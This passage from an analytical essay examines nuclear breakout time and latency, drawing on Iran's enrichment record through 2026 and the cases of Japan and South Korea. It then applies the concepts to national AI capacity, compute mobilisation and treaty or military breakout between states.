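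The chance that a secret plant will stay secret is much harder to estimate. The Carnegie Endowment (2015) noted that Iran had repeatedly tried to sneak out. Iran's two main enrichment plants, Natanz and Fordow, began as undeclared sites. An Iranian opposition group exposed Natanz in 2002, and the American, British and French governments exposed Fordow in 2009, each before the plant had enriched any uranium. American and IAEA officials have said they are confident they would detect a breakout at secret sites as well as declared ones. The Iranian record partly supports them, but it includes only the sites that somebody found.

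The chance that a secret site is discovered depends heavily on how long it takes to build. Suppose, purely for illustration, that intelligence services have a 5% chance of finding it each month. Their chance of finding it during two years of construction would be 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71%. If Iran needed only six months to equip a tunnel it had already dug, that chance would fall to about 26%. Whatever the true monthly figure, a state that prepares its sites in advance gives outsiders fewer chances to notice.

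### Three years at one week

Iran began enriching to 60% in April 2021. The table shows how US officials' estimates changed before and after that.

| Date of estimate | Material for one weapon | Complete weapon |
|---|---|---|
| October 2013 | 2–3 months | Up to 1 year |
| Under the deal, from 2016 | 1 year | – |
| March 2022 | As little as 1 week | – |
| July 2024 | 1–2 weeks | – |
| Shortly before the June 2025 strikes | Probably less than 1 week | 3–6 months |
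| After the June 2025 strikes | – | 9–12 months |

The estimate of less than a week came from the Defense Intelligence Agency in May 2025. The estimates for a complete weapon in the last two rows come from *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear programme*, a May 2026 Reuters report in The Straits Times that relied on anonymous sources.

Just before the strikes, then, nearly all of the three to six months was weaponisation time. Sherman's 2013 figures implied about nine months for weaponisation. The estimate may have fallen because of the quiet weapons work that Brewer describes, or because the agencies assumed a simpler device.

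Iran spent more than three years within about a week of having its first bomb's worth of material. The IAEA had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons programme when the bombing began, according to Murphy (2026) in *Explainer-The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme*. Iran had good reasons to hold back. ECFR argues that American and Israeli intelligence had penetrated the programme so deeply that Iran could hardly advance without being bombed first. It adds that a finished weapon would not stop all attacks, and that building one would isolate Iran from Arab states, China and possibly Russia.

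Those years of restraint are weaker evidence about the future than they seem. If Iran had had a 3% chance of trying to build a bomb each month, or roughly 30% a year, there would still have been about a 30% chance of no attempt in the 39 months from March 2022 to June 2025.

The attacks may also have changed what Iran's leaders want, which a count of centrifuges would not show. *From Nuclear Threshold to Nuclear Weapons?*, published by the Israeli security institute INSS, quotes Ali Shamkhani, an adviser to the supreme leader and a former defence minister. He said in October 2025 that he would support developing a bomb if he could return to the 1990s. *Irans Nukleardoktrin im Wandel* (Zamirirad, 2026) describes Iranian doctrine as moving from calculated latency to calculated ambiguity.

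### How the estimate grew while the uranium survived

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. The twelve-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%. At 42 kg per significant quantity, that is enough for ten bombs if enriched further. The IAEA and Western governments believe most of this uranium survived.

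According to the Reuters report, US intelligence agencies nevertheless raised their estimate of the time Iran would need for a bomb to about nine months to a year, up from three to six months. The longer estimate makes sense because the old one assumed that Iran had working plants as well as uranium. Now Iran would have to recover the material from sites that its enemies were watching, assemble working centrifuges somewhere, and obtain other processing equipment. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* (2025) reported that Israel had struck a uranium conversion facility at Isfahan. Israel had also killed leading nuclear scientists.

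Iran could reverse a delay of this kind more easily than the loss of its uranium. Starting from the 60% material, it would need only about 62 of the 5,360 SWU required to make a bomb from natural uranium, or about 1%. If Iran rebuilt or revealed even a modest enrichment plant, the estimate could quickly fall again. If it lost its whole enriched stockpile, it would have to start from natural uranium and do more than 80 times as much enrichment work for the first bomb.

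That helps explain why another war did not change the estimate. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and a truce in April ended the heaviest fighting. American strikes concentrated on conventional forces, leaders and arms factories, though Israel hit some nuclear targets, including a uranium-processing plant. After two months of war, the intelligence estimate was still about nine months to a year. Brewer told Reuters that, as far as anyone knew, Iran still had all its nuclear material, probably deep underground where American munitions could not reach it.

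The real delay may be longer. Albright thinks the killing of scientists has made it much less certain that an Iranian bomb would work. People who have built and tested components have practical skill that their successors cannot get from documents. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, and other officials argue that the destruction of Iran's air defences also reduces the danger, because Iran could no longer protect its sites during a rush for a bomb. Rubio's argument is about response time, since a government that can strike at will needs less warning.

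The estimate also counts from a decision that outsiders might miss, so a bomb could be less than a year away even if the estimate is right. By the start of December 2026, more than seventeen months had passed since the June 2025 strikes, longer than the estimated nine to twelve months. If Iran had decided in July 2025 to build a bomb, and the estimate was right, it would have finished by the middle of 2026. There is no public evidence that it did.

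### The loss of inspection

Before June 2025, IAEA inspectors were in Iran's nuclear facilities almost every day. The agency stopped its checks when the attacks began and withdrew all its inspectors at the end of June for their safety, according to its report of 13 November 2026, published in Persian in Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. An agreement reached in Cairo in September set out procedures for resuming inspections, but Iran declared it void on 20 November 2025.

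Shortly before the attacks, Iran declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June 2025, but the bombing began that day and the visit was cancelled (Murphy and Götz, 2026, *IAEA besorgt über iranische Urananreicherungsanlage in Isfahan*). In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was, what condition it was in or whether it held nuclear material.

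The agency also cannot verify the 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, or another 8,599.6 kg enriched to lower levels, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. It therefore said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material. This statement reflects the agency's lack of information and is not evidence that Iran has diverted anything.

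The best guess is that much of Iran's highly enriched uranium is in tunnels at Isfahan. CafeF's *Kho uranium làm giàu cao của Iran ở đâu*, a Vietnamese summary from December 2026, says satellite images showed a truck taking 18 blue containers into the tunnels four days before the first attack. The IAEA suspects the containers held highly enriched uranium, and estimates that more than 200 kg of the 60% material could be there, enough for nearly five bombs. In March 2026 Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, said he had seen no sign of it being moved. Some of the rest may be at Natanz, and the strikes may have destroyed some.

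Satellites are a poor substitute for inspectors. In November 2026 Albright's institute reported rapid building at Behjatabad, a fortified site inside a mountain between Isfahan and Natanz. The institute thought the site might be for missiles or other major weapons but could not rule out a nuclear purpose, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *معهد أميركي يرصد منشأة إيرانية محصنة تحت الأرض قيد البناء السريع*. There is similar uncertainty about Pickaxe Mountain, an underground site near Natanz where images showed more construction in 2026. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, could neither confirm nor refute reports that Iran had moved centrifuges there, according to Hindustan Times' *Construction of new underground facility underway near Iran's Isfahan, satellite images show*. President Trump said on 26 November that the United States had seen no "real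 activity" at Pickaxe Mountain but would hit it if it resumed strikes.

Diplomacy had not restored access by early December. The IAEA's board had referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September. Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* reported that the United States, France, Germany and Britain demanded on 19 November that inspectors return at once. The day before, Iran, Russia and China had declared that full inspections could resume only after the attacks and threats ended. Iran had also ruled out sending its enriched uranium abroad. On 29 November Mohammad Eslami, the head of its atomic energy organisation, said that the IAEA had no right to inspect the bombed sites unless it condemned the bombing. Inspectors had visited the Bushehr power plant during the year, but they learned nothing there about the missing uranium.

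Outsiders can't now calculate Iran's breakout time properly, because they don't know how much uranium Iran can reach or how many centrifuges still work. The strikes lengthened the time to a bomb, but detection may now take longer too. Before June 2025, inspectors would probably have noticed a diversion of declared material within days, so outsiders would have had nearly all of the three to six months as warning. The later estimate is about six months longer, so if outsiders now took more than about six months to notice that Iran had started, they would have less warning than before the attacks.

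### Why governments still use it

The case for breakout time is that it tracks the slowest step that inspectors can see. Enriching natural uranium requires hundreds or thousands of machines, which inspectors can count, and they can also weigh the uranium. But weapons research can take place in ordinary laboratories and leave few traces. Once a state has enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb, which weighs less than 30 kg, it can also move the material, and a government that wanted to stop the project would no longer know where to strike. Even if weaponisation takes longer than enrichment, the enrichment stage may be the last good chance to intervene.

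Critics reply that the number drew attention away from weapons work and secret sites. Acton complained in 2014 that negotiations were stalling over how many centrifuges Iran could run at inspected plants, though its most likely route to a bomb did not run through those plants. This criticism fits the public debate better than the deal itself. The deal banned several kinds of weapons-related research, and its monitoring of uranium ore and centrifuge parts would have made a secret plant harder to supply. But the Obama administration used breakout time to promote the deal, and later governments picked up the habit of judging Iran by it.

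Breakout time became much less useful as a measure once it approached zero. In early 2022 Iran had roughly 33 kg of 60% uranium, less than one bomb's worth. By June 2025 it had enough for ten bombs, but the official estimate of breakout time had only fallen from as little as one week to probably less than one week.

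## Nuclear latency: how it is defined, measured and used

In its broader sense, latency also covers countries that have no enrichment or reprocessing plant, and so no breakout time to calculate, but could build a bomb within a few years if they wanted one. In *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, Sagan asked how quickly governments, which start from very different levels of skill and equipment, could develop a weapon if they chose to.

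### Latency, hedging and weapons programmes

Specialists disagree about how much a country must have before it counts as latent. *Exploring Nuclear Latency* (Pilat, 2014) includes facilities, materials, resources and expertise, even the tacit knowledge that engineers gain only by practice. *Hedging Our Bets* (Whitlark and Mehta, 2019) uses a narrower technical test, which is whether a country has a working enrichment or reprocessing plant. Counting countries with any civil nuclear programme gives as many as 69 latent states, while requiring large-scale fuel production leaves five: Argentina, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the Netherlands. In *Nuclear “Latency” and its Discontents*, Ford (2024) calls the concept "slippery", though he thinks countries gain some deterrence from being close to a bomb.

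Loose definitions have led to some alarming claims. In 2004 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, cited estimates that 40 or more countries knew how to make nuclear weapons. He added that if they also had the fissile material, only their good intentions would stop them. Sagan traces how others dropped the condition about fissile material. By 2005 Greenpeace was attributing to ElBaradei the claim that 35 to 40 countries could build a bomb in several months.

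Hedging means maintaining latency deliberately. Ariel Levite, a former Israeli nuclear official, introduced the term in 2002 for a strategy of keeping open, or appearing to keep open, a fairly quick route to the bomb. A hedging government wants the option of building a bomb but has not decided to build one, whereas a government with a weapons programme has decided to and has people working on it. Two countries could therefore have identical centrifuges while one is hedging and the other is working on a bomb.

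Energy policy explains less about why states acquire nuclear latency than governments usually claim. Whitlark and Mehta count 32 countries that have had latency at some time. Ten of them are or were nuclear-weapon states, another 17 had a weapons programme at some point, and the other five, including Canada and Belgium, had purely civilian programmes. In their statistical analysis, alliances, lasting rivalries and economic capacity predicted which states acquired latency, while energy consumption and worries about access to energy markets generally did not.

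### Japan and South Korea

Japan is the standard example of a latent state. It enriches uranium for reactor fuel at Rokkasho and has been building a large reprocessing plant there since 1993, with repeated delays. An older Japanese plant and contracted plants in Britain and France have already separated plutonium from Japan's spent fuel. According to official Japanese accounts, the total was about 44 tonnes at the end of 2024, with roughly 8.6 tonnes in Japan and the rest in Britain and France. At the IAEA's 8 kg per significant quantity, the domestic stock alone is enough for more than 1,000 bombs.

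Most of this plutonium came from ordinary power reactors, so it contains more plutonium-240 than weapons designers prefer. Plutonium-240 releases neutrons spontaneously, which can start the chain reaction too early and make the explosion smaller. A bomb is harder to design with this plutonium but still possible, and the IAEA applies the same 8 kg threshold to it. The IAEA also inspects the material in Japan, so Japan could not easily divert it without other governments finding out.

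Estimates of how long Japan would need to build a nuclear weapon range from almost no time to several years. Journalists often describe it as a screwdriver's turn from a bomb, which Fuhrmann (2024), in *Influence Without Arms*, calls a bit of an exaggeration. In 2016, US Vice President Joe Biden said Japan could go nuclear "virtually overnight". But an internal Japanese government study, which the newspaper *Sankei Shimbun* described in 2006, estimated three to five years for a prototype warhead. The longer estimate is more believable for a weapon that the armed forces could use, because Japan has the nuclear material but is not known to have built or tested the other parts of a modern warhead.

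It is harder to settle whether Japan is hedging. Whitlark and Mehta describe its present aims as purely civilian. Fuhrmann quotes two former defence ministers who valued the country's nuclear technology as a deterrent, and an unnamed defence official who thought Japan would start building nuclear weapons if a North Korean missile hit its soil. Both accounts may be right, because a government can build a fuel industry for electricity and some of its officials can later come to see it as a deterrent too.

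South Korea has more than two dozen power reactors, advanced industry and its own ballistic missiles, but no enrichment or reprocessing plant. Its nuclear agreement with the United States restricts both activities. President Yoon Suk-yeol nevertheless said in 2023 that his country could build a nuclear weapon within a year. That would be very fast, because South Korea would first have to build a plant to make the fissile material, probably by reprocessing spent fuel.

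By 2025 about three-quarters of South Koreans supported having their own nuclear weapons, according to polling by the Asan Institute in Seoul. Some conservative politicians asked only for the same latency as Japan. In November 2025 the United States said in a joint statement with South Korea that it supported a process leading to civilian enrichment and reprocessing there, but left the terms for later talks. The government of Yoon's successor, Lee Jae-myung, insisted that it wanted the technology for industrial reasons, and his foreign minister warned that talk of weapons would make the technology harder to get.

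In *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?*, political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann (2026) lists three conditions for using nuclear latency: the means to make fissile material, the ability to reassure others that the state is not bent on arming, and stakes high enough to make its threats believable. He names Germany, the Netherlands and Japan as particularly well placed to use latency. As of August 2026, South Korea still lacked the means to make fissile material.

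### Two ways to measure it

One way to measure latency is to add up the general resources a bomb project would draw on. In 1984 Stephen Meyer, a political scientist, compiled ten indicators, including uranium deposits, electricity supply, steel production and various kinds of specialists. He could not count some of the specialists directly, so he treated a country as having nuclear engineers if it had operated a research reactor for three years, and as having experts in explosives and electronics if it had a motor industry, or if it both assembled cars and made radios or televisions. By this method, 34 countries were capable of building a bomb in 1982.

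Richard Stoll later updated the data and found 48 such countries in 1992. But he also assumed that any state could buy uranium on the world market, so part of the apparent spread came from this change in criteria. In 2007, Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke dropped three of the indicators and brought back a test for uranium. A country's score is the number of the remaining seven indicators it meets.

Sagan shows what this does to North Korea. In 2001 it had already separated plutonium at Yongbyon, and it would test a bomb five years later. Trinidad and Tobago had never run a research reactor. The indicators he reports as missing give these scores:

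| Indicator in 2001 | North Korea | Trinidad and Tobago |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium deposits or produced uranium | 1 | 0 |
| Metallurgists | 1 | 1 |
| Chemical engineers | 0 | 1 |
| Nitric acid production | 0 | 1 |
| Electricity supply | 1 | 1 |
| Nuclear engineers | 1 | 0 |
| Electronics and explosives specialists | 0 | 1 |
| **Score** | **4** | **5** |

Counting plants instead ranks North Korea above Trinidad and Tobago, because only North Korea had a reprocessing plant. The index also gave Colombia, Peru, Thailand and Venezuela the maximum score for 2001, though none of them could make fissile material.

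Sagan's main objection is that these indices include what is easy to count and leave out fissile material. Adding up the indicators makes this worse, because a car factory can offset a lack of uranium in a country's score. He also argues that the indices fail to separate speed from self-sufficiency, which is how far a state could run a long weapons project without outside help. A country that imports a complete reprocessing plant may not be self-sufficient, but it could get a bomb much sooner than a country with excellent steelworks and no plant.

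A more recent index, by Bradley Smith and William Spaniel, avoids giving every indicator equal weight. It treats a state's nuclear proficiency as a hidden quantity, much as an examiner infers a student's ability from answers to questions of varying difficulty. The basic model for such a test is:

probability that a state has item j = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−b(j) × (θ − a(j))))

Here θ is the state's proficiency, a(j) is the difficulty of the item, and b(j) is how sharply the item separates proficient states from the rest. The method estimates all three from data on which states have which items. If only highly proficient states enrich uranium, for example, enrichment raises the estimate of θ much more than electricity does. The method solves much of the problem with weights and also gives a margin of uncertainty, but θ is not a length of time. A state that scores 1.5 is ahead of one that scores 1.0,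 but nobody can convert the difference into months.

Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach instead listed the world's enrichment and reprocessing plants. They started with the 69 countries that had operated a research reactor, searched trade journals and other open records on each, and included a plant only if they had at least two independent sources for it. Their first version covered 241 plants in 31 countries between 1939 and 2012. A later version, Fuhrmann's *Nuclear Latency Dataset*, has 253. It lists each plant's years of operation, technology and size, any foreign help, and whether the state built it in secret. More than two-thirds of the 31 countries had built at least one plant secretly, so the data may well be missing some plants from recent years.

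A simple yes-or-no test based on these data treats a laboratory that handles grams of plutonium the same as a factory that handles tonnes. Fuhrmann's later book therefore separates partial from full latency. Full latency means a state could produce enough material for at least one bomb. According to Lodgaard's review of the book, 13 countries reached partial latency and went no further, 10 stopped at full latency, and 10 built weapons.

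Even a good list of a country's plants shows when it could have a weapon only if making fissile material is the slowest step. Japan and South Korea show why. Under the earlier rule, the time to a weapon is the longer of material production and weapons preparation, plus final assembly. For illustration, assume that Japan has its plutonium ready, that South Korea needs 18 months to build a small reprocessing plant and separate enough plutonium, and that final assembly takes each country two months.

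| Time to prepare the non-nuclear parts | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 8 months | 20 months |
| 24 months | 26 months | 26 months |

Japan's plants put it a year ahead of South Korea if the weapons work is quick. If that work takes two years, the plants make no difference, because South Korea can produce its plutonium in the meantime. A plant count would be the same in both cases. The broad indices might provide some information about the weapons work, since they include metallurgists and explosives specialists, but they do not measure how long the work would take.

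Politics can also affect how soon a state could get the bomb. Sagan criticises engineers' estimates for ignoring how urgently a leader wants it and whether the state's bureaucracy can manage the project. He calls a single measure of latency a "quixotic" goal and recommends studying how particular technical thresholds affect political decisions.

### How a state could use a bomb it has not built

In 1977 Ivan Kukoč, a Yugoslav general, warned that his country would arm itself with nuclear weapons if anyone attacked it. Yugoslavia had a few research reactors and a small reprocessing plant. Fuhrmann opens *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, a chapter of his book, with this threat and identifies three ways in which such a warning could work. An attacker might fear that its victim would build a bomb afterwards and keep it, or finish one during the war and use it. It might also suspect that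 the victim already had one.

A threat to use a bomb during the war depends heavily on how quickly the state could build one. A state that needs six months to build a bomb can hardly deter an enemy that expects to win in three weeks. Fuhrmann thinks latency would help against a rapid invasion, such as the US invasion of Iraq in 2003, only if the state was within days of a weapon. In slower or smaller conflicts, a longer build time might be enough.

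Latency may be more useful against a friendly state. Tristan Volpe, another political scientist, studies how weaker states have used the threat of building a bomb to win concessions from superpowers. According to the Carnegie Endowment summary of his 2023 book, *Leveraging Latency*, this worked for some states over the past seven decades and failed for many others. Volpe (2017), in *Atomic Leverage*, attributes the difference to a "sweet spot" between too little latency, which makes the threat unbelievable, and too much, which may lead the stronger state to doubt that a concession would stop the project and turn to sanctions or force.

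The logic is easy to put in numbers. Let p be the chance that the weaker state builds a bomb if it gets nothing, q the chance that it builds one even after a concession, and L the harm a bomb would do to the stronger state. The most the stronger state should pay is:

largest worthwhile concession = (p − q) × L

| Latency (illustrative figures) | p | q | Largest concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 5% | 5% of L |
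| Middling | 60% | 10% | 50% of L |
| Very high | 90% | 70% | 20% of L |

Between the second and third rows, the threat becomes more believable, but the promise to stop becomes much less believable, and the state's bargaining power falls.

There is some evidence that allies do gain. Whitlark and Mehta cite West Germany, which drove a hard bargain with the United States during the Cold War in return for giving up nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann finds that latent American allies with restrained programmes eventually get more US troops on their soil. He interprets this as Washington trying to reassure them before they go further. Using data on diplomatic events, Mattiacci, Mehta and Whitlark (*Atomic Ambiguity*, 2022) found that the United States made more cooperative overtures to states with declared laboratory-scale plants. The relationship reversed for states that tried to keep their plants secret.

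### Does latency deter attack?

Studies differ on whether countries with nuclear latency face fewer disputes. Fuhrmann and Tkach ran a first test on pairs of countries from 1945 to 2000, checking whether one country started a militarised dispute with the other each year. These disputes include threats and displays of force as well as fighting. With other factors held at their averages, a latent target was nearly 40% less likely to face a dispute than a non-latent one. The result remained statistically significant when they accounted for active weapons programmes, but they called their findings far from definitive.

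Mehta and Whitlark tested how latency relates to a range of military and bargaining outcomes and concluded that it "invites coercion without producing deterrence". They found no significant link between latency and being the target of a violent dispute, but latent states were more likely to face American sanctions. The disagreement may arise because latency discourages threats and shows of force but not serious attacks, or because violent disputes are so rare that a real effect would be hard to detect.

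Neither result proves cause and effect, because states do not acquire enrichment plants at random. If rivalry drives a state to seek latency, that state was probably already more likely to be attacked, which would hide any deterrent benefit. Other latent states, such as the Netherlands, are rich, have powerful allies and would seldom be attacked with or without centrifuges. Including them could make latency look more protective than it is.

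Fuhrmann's book tries to deal with this by following rivals over time. His data cover pairs of rival states from 1946 to 2010, with the similarity of their votes at the United Nations as a measure of how far their foreign policies agree. He compares the change after one rival acquires an enrichment or reprocessing plant with the change in similar pairs where neither does:

estimated effect = change in pairs that gained latency − change in comparison pairs

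This removes fixed differences between countries, provided the two groups would otherwise have followed similar paths. He also separates states that were racing for a bomb from those that showed restraint. The rivals' policies became 8 to 12% more similar when the new latent state showed restraint, an effect that lasted at least six years, but 10 to 32% less similar when it was racing for a bomb.

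Fuhrmann's *Reaping Rewards* (2024), the statistical chapter of the book, also examines fatal disputes, crises and troop deployments. According to his summary of the book's findings, restrained latent states had fewer international crises and could deter their rivals from building nuclear weapons. Latency was a much less reliable deterrent for states without restraint, which also ran a significant risk of preventive attack. This partly reconciles the earlier studies, because an average over both groups could be positive, negative or close to zero depending on which states and outcomes the researchers included.

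The weak point is how Fuhrmann coded restraint. He classified states by what they were actually doing, often using documents released decades later, which a rival does not have when it must decide. He acknowledges that governments, and even officials within one government, can read the same programme differently, so he treats his statistics as secondary to his case studies.

Former Iranian president Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani once said that after Iran mastered the nuclear fuel cycle, its neighbours would understand that attacking it was foolhardy. When Iran was attacked in June 2025, it had enough material for ten bombs but no known weapons programme. This suggests Iran was hedging, but its enemies did not trust it to stop short of building a bomb. Japan has enough plutonium within the country for about a thousand bombs, yet no government has threatened to destroy its plants.

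## What AI latency and an AI breakout would mean

Japan is also the model for the most direct attempt to apply nuclear latency to AI. In *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy*, Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026) propose that Europe keep the means to build its own AI models without building them, roughly as Japan has kept plutonium without building nuclear weapons. They call this "AI latency" and define it as the capacity to build a "good enough" model quickly in a crisis.

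### Latency as insurance against losing access

Ward-Jackson and McBride describe a crisis in which Europe loses access to frontier AI models. Most of these models come from the United States and China, and a foreign government or supplier could withdraw them once European companies and public services depend on them. Ward-Jackson and McBride think competing at the frontier would cost Europe too much. They cite an estimate that fully European digital infrastructure would take $300 billion and ten years to build.

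Their plan has five elements. The first is a permanent laboratory that adapts open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Singapore's SEA-LION programme already does this with American and Chinese models. The second is shared data centres and specialist datasets on European soil. The third is engineers who know every step of building a model, and the fourth is government offices that practise switching from one supplier to another. The fifth is an advance agreement among the participating countries on what counts as a crisis, such as sudden export restrictions or a cut in access that affected critical sectors. Ward-Jackson and McBride compare this to Article 5 of the NATO treaty, under which members treat an attack on one as an attack on all. Without an agreed trigger, they expect paralysis just when Europe needs to act.

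AI latency in this sense is the ability to replace a service. The proposal does not define "quickly" in months or include a test for "good enough", and a model that can answer tax letters may be useless for air defence. Part of the replacement could take almost no time, because a state can download open weights today and keep them. How long that copy stays good enough depends on how fast frontier models improve and whether foreign developers keep publishing weights, neither of which Europe controls.

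Anton Leicht, who studies how middle powers should respond to AI, sets a much higher requirement. According to Reed's summary of a podcast interview with him, if the United States restricted access and bargaining failed, the only true hedge would be for allies to build their own frontier model, at a cost of about $500 billion. An adapted open model might keep public services running, but a country that feared falling behind militarily would need something much closer to the frontier.

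Ward-Jackson and McBride also expect AI latency to deter. It might deter a supplier from cutting off a customer that could replace the service, because the supplier would gain little. But nothing in the plan would let Europe threaten a rival with a new weapon, as Japan implicitly can.

### Measuring a country's compute

Pruet and colleagues suggest two national statistics. National Inference Compute is the sustained rate at which a country can produce model output of a given quality. They would measure it in tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, or some other unit of useful output. Compute Mobilization Latency is the time between a government's decision to use computing for a national purpose and when that capacity comes online. They give no values for any country.

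The second statistic matters because a country can have a lot of compute that its government cannot use in an emergency. Hazy Research's *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference* (2025) proposes a measure similar to the first statistic, multiplying the useful output a country gets from each watt by the power it can use. The Stanford group estimates that using local computers outside data centres would immediately add 30 to 40% to usable American inference capacity. That would raise National Inference Compute, but a defence ministry could hardly run a secret project on machines in millions of homes and offices.

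Suppose country A has enough compute to do 100 units of work a month and country B enough to do 40, and both governments order mobilisation on the same day. After a month, B has all its compute working on the project. A has only a tenth of its compute on the project, and can't add the rest until the end of the year. By then B has done 440 units of work and A has done 110. A then gains 60 units a month, so it needs another five and a half months to catch up, despite having two and a half times as much compute.

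Neither statistic measures whether the models can do the required military work. A country could also score well on inference and still lack the large connected clusters it would need to train a better model. Mobilisation ends when the chips are running, before anyone has used them to make anything.

Strategic latency, an older idea from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, is much broader. It covers technologies whose military potential nobody has yet realised or, sometimes, even noticed. Pruet and colleagues use the marine chronometer as a historical example. Its makers intended it for commercial navigation, but by letting sailors work out their longitude, it exposed countries that had been safe from European navies. Anyone who watches only military laboratories would miss such a change. But strategic latency describes only a technology's potential,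 not which state could exploit it or how many months that would take.

### Two meanings of an AI breakout

Writers on AI treaties usually use "breakout" to mean that a state reaches an AI capability an agreement forbids, or overtakes a rival that has paused. Writers on war use it to mean that a state turns an AI lead into the means of defeating another state, which could happen years after a breakout in the treaty sense.

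*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) uses breakout time in the treaty sense, defining it as the time until a state has dangerous AI capabilities, probably in violation of an agreement. The paper comes from the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours a worldwide halt to frontier AI. In MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the main forbidden capability is superintelligence, meaning AI much better than experts in every field of thought. A state leaving the treaty would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender its large chip clusters, leaving it little to break out with. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice and does not require the departing state to give up its nuclear plants.

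A country can also break out in the treaty sense even if it never signed the treaty. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers a lagging non-signatory that acquires enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit. That would put it roughly level with the leading members, which might then want to leave the treaty.

The nuclear distinction between breakout and sneak-out has a counterpart in AI agreements. In Plan A, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the United States and China pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* considers the open collapse of the deal a bigger danger than a covert project. For Iran, the Congressional Research Service thought the secret route more likely. The size of the equipment may explain the difference. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a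 summary of an interview about the plan, estimates that about 99% of AI-relevant compute is in large data centres that states could declare, and argues that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep up.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, describes a scenario in which a state breaks out in the treaty sense but still loses the race to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A follower starts six months behind a leader that has paused, and needs 12 months of secret work to catch up. The leader never notices and stays paused for the full 36 months, so the follower takes the lead after a year and holds it for at least two more. But once ahead, the follower can no longer learn from the leader's advances, and its own research runs at only about 13% of the leader's speed. The leader restarts on schedule and still reaches that level of AI first, in month 39.6. The figures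 are assumptions, and Gan concedes that the breakout is decisive only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself.

A temporary lead would be valuable if the follower could turn it into military power before losing it. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale uses "breakout" in the military sense and estimates that a state would need two to five years to become able to disarm a nuclear rival. On that estimate, Gan's follower might finish just in time or fall nearly three years short. Pimpale counts from when a state achieves "a sufficient AI lead", which may be well after it decides to seek one. If gaining the lead took 18 months, the time from the decision would be three and a half to six and a half years.

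What a government should watch for depends on how it plans to respond. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence in which rivals sabotage any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance. Saboteurs would have to disrupt a model's training before it finished, and Pimpale points out that attacks on AI infrastructure come too late once the weapons it helped to build are in place. A government relying on sabotage therefore needs warning of the AI capability. A government that plans to add missiles and submarines could wait for signs of the weapons themselves, if it could build fast enough.

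### Start, stages and end points

AI breakout time is the time a state needs to turn a specified stock of compute, models and people into a specified military capability, starting when its leaders order that the project take priority over civilian uses. A usable definition needs a fixed start and end, which here are the order and the capability. The stock is the chips the government can control, the models whose weights it can use, and the engineers, scientists and officers it can assign.

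People are the hardest part of this stock to value. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that strategic advantage may soon depend less on scarce experts and more on compute and electricity. Its example is the search for new ways to factor large numbers, since much encryption relies on factoring being difficult. AI agents could generate and test a thousand new algorithms in a few minutes for a few hundred dollars. If each attempt independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of working, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. But copies of the same model tend to fail in the same ways, so the true figure would be lower. The argument is much stronger for mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, than for an undersea sensor that a crew has to test at sea.

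Between the decision and the end point, the state has to complete four stages.

| Stage | It ends when |
|---|---|
| Mobilise compute | the government controls enough working chips and electricity |
| Reach the capability | a model can reliably do the work the project needs |
| Develop military uses | a weapon, sensor or cyber tool works in realistic tests |
| Field them at scale | trained forces have enough of them to reach the end point |

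Compute Mobilization Latency covers the first stage. A state without enough chips would have to buy them and perhaps build somewhere to put them. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* reports that the fastest frontier data centre so far took around four months to build. AI latency, as Ward-Jackson and McBride use the term, covers the first two stages, although their "good enough" model might not be capable enough for the third. In an interview with Pruet and colleagues, former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig argued that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on how well the armed forces absorb it, which concerns the last two stages.

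The stages can overlap, so adding their lengths gives an upper limit on the total time. Engineers can design a drone while other teams are still improving the model that will fly it, and officers can train on early versions.

Writers often call the end of the process a "decisive strategic advantage", but they define it differently. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes it as one state greatly outmatching its competitors militarily. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adds that the state must be able to sustain its position indefinitely, which nobody could confirm on the day the state reached it. An estimate in months needs an end point that an analyst could recognise, and there are three obvious candidates.

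One possible AI breakout is gaining the ability to disable a rival with cyber operations. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes a possible "wonder weapon" that could override cyber defences and disable an enemy's command-and-control systems. An estimate of breakout time would have to state which systems fail and for how long. Defenders repair networks and learn from an attack which weaknesses to fix, so a two-day failure would be decisive only if the attacker had forces ready to exploit it. Missile submarines already at sea with orders aboard might still be able to retaliate.

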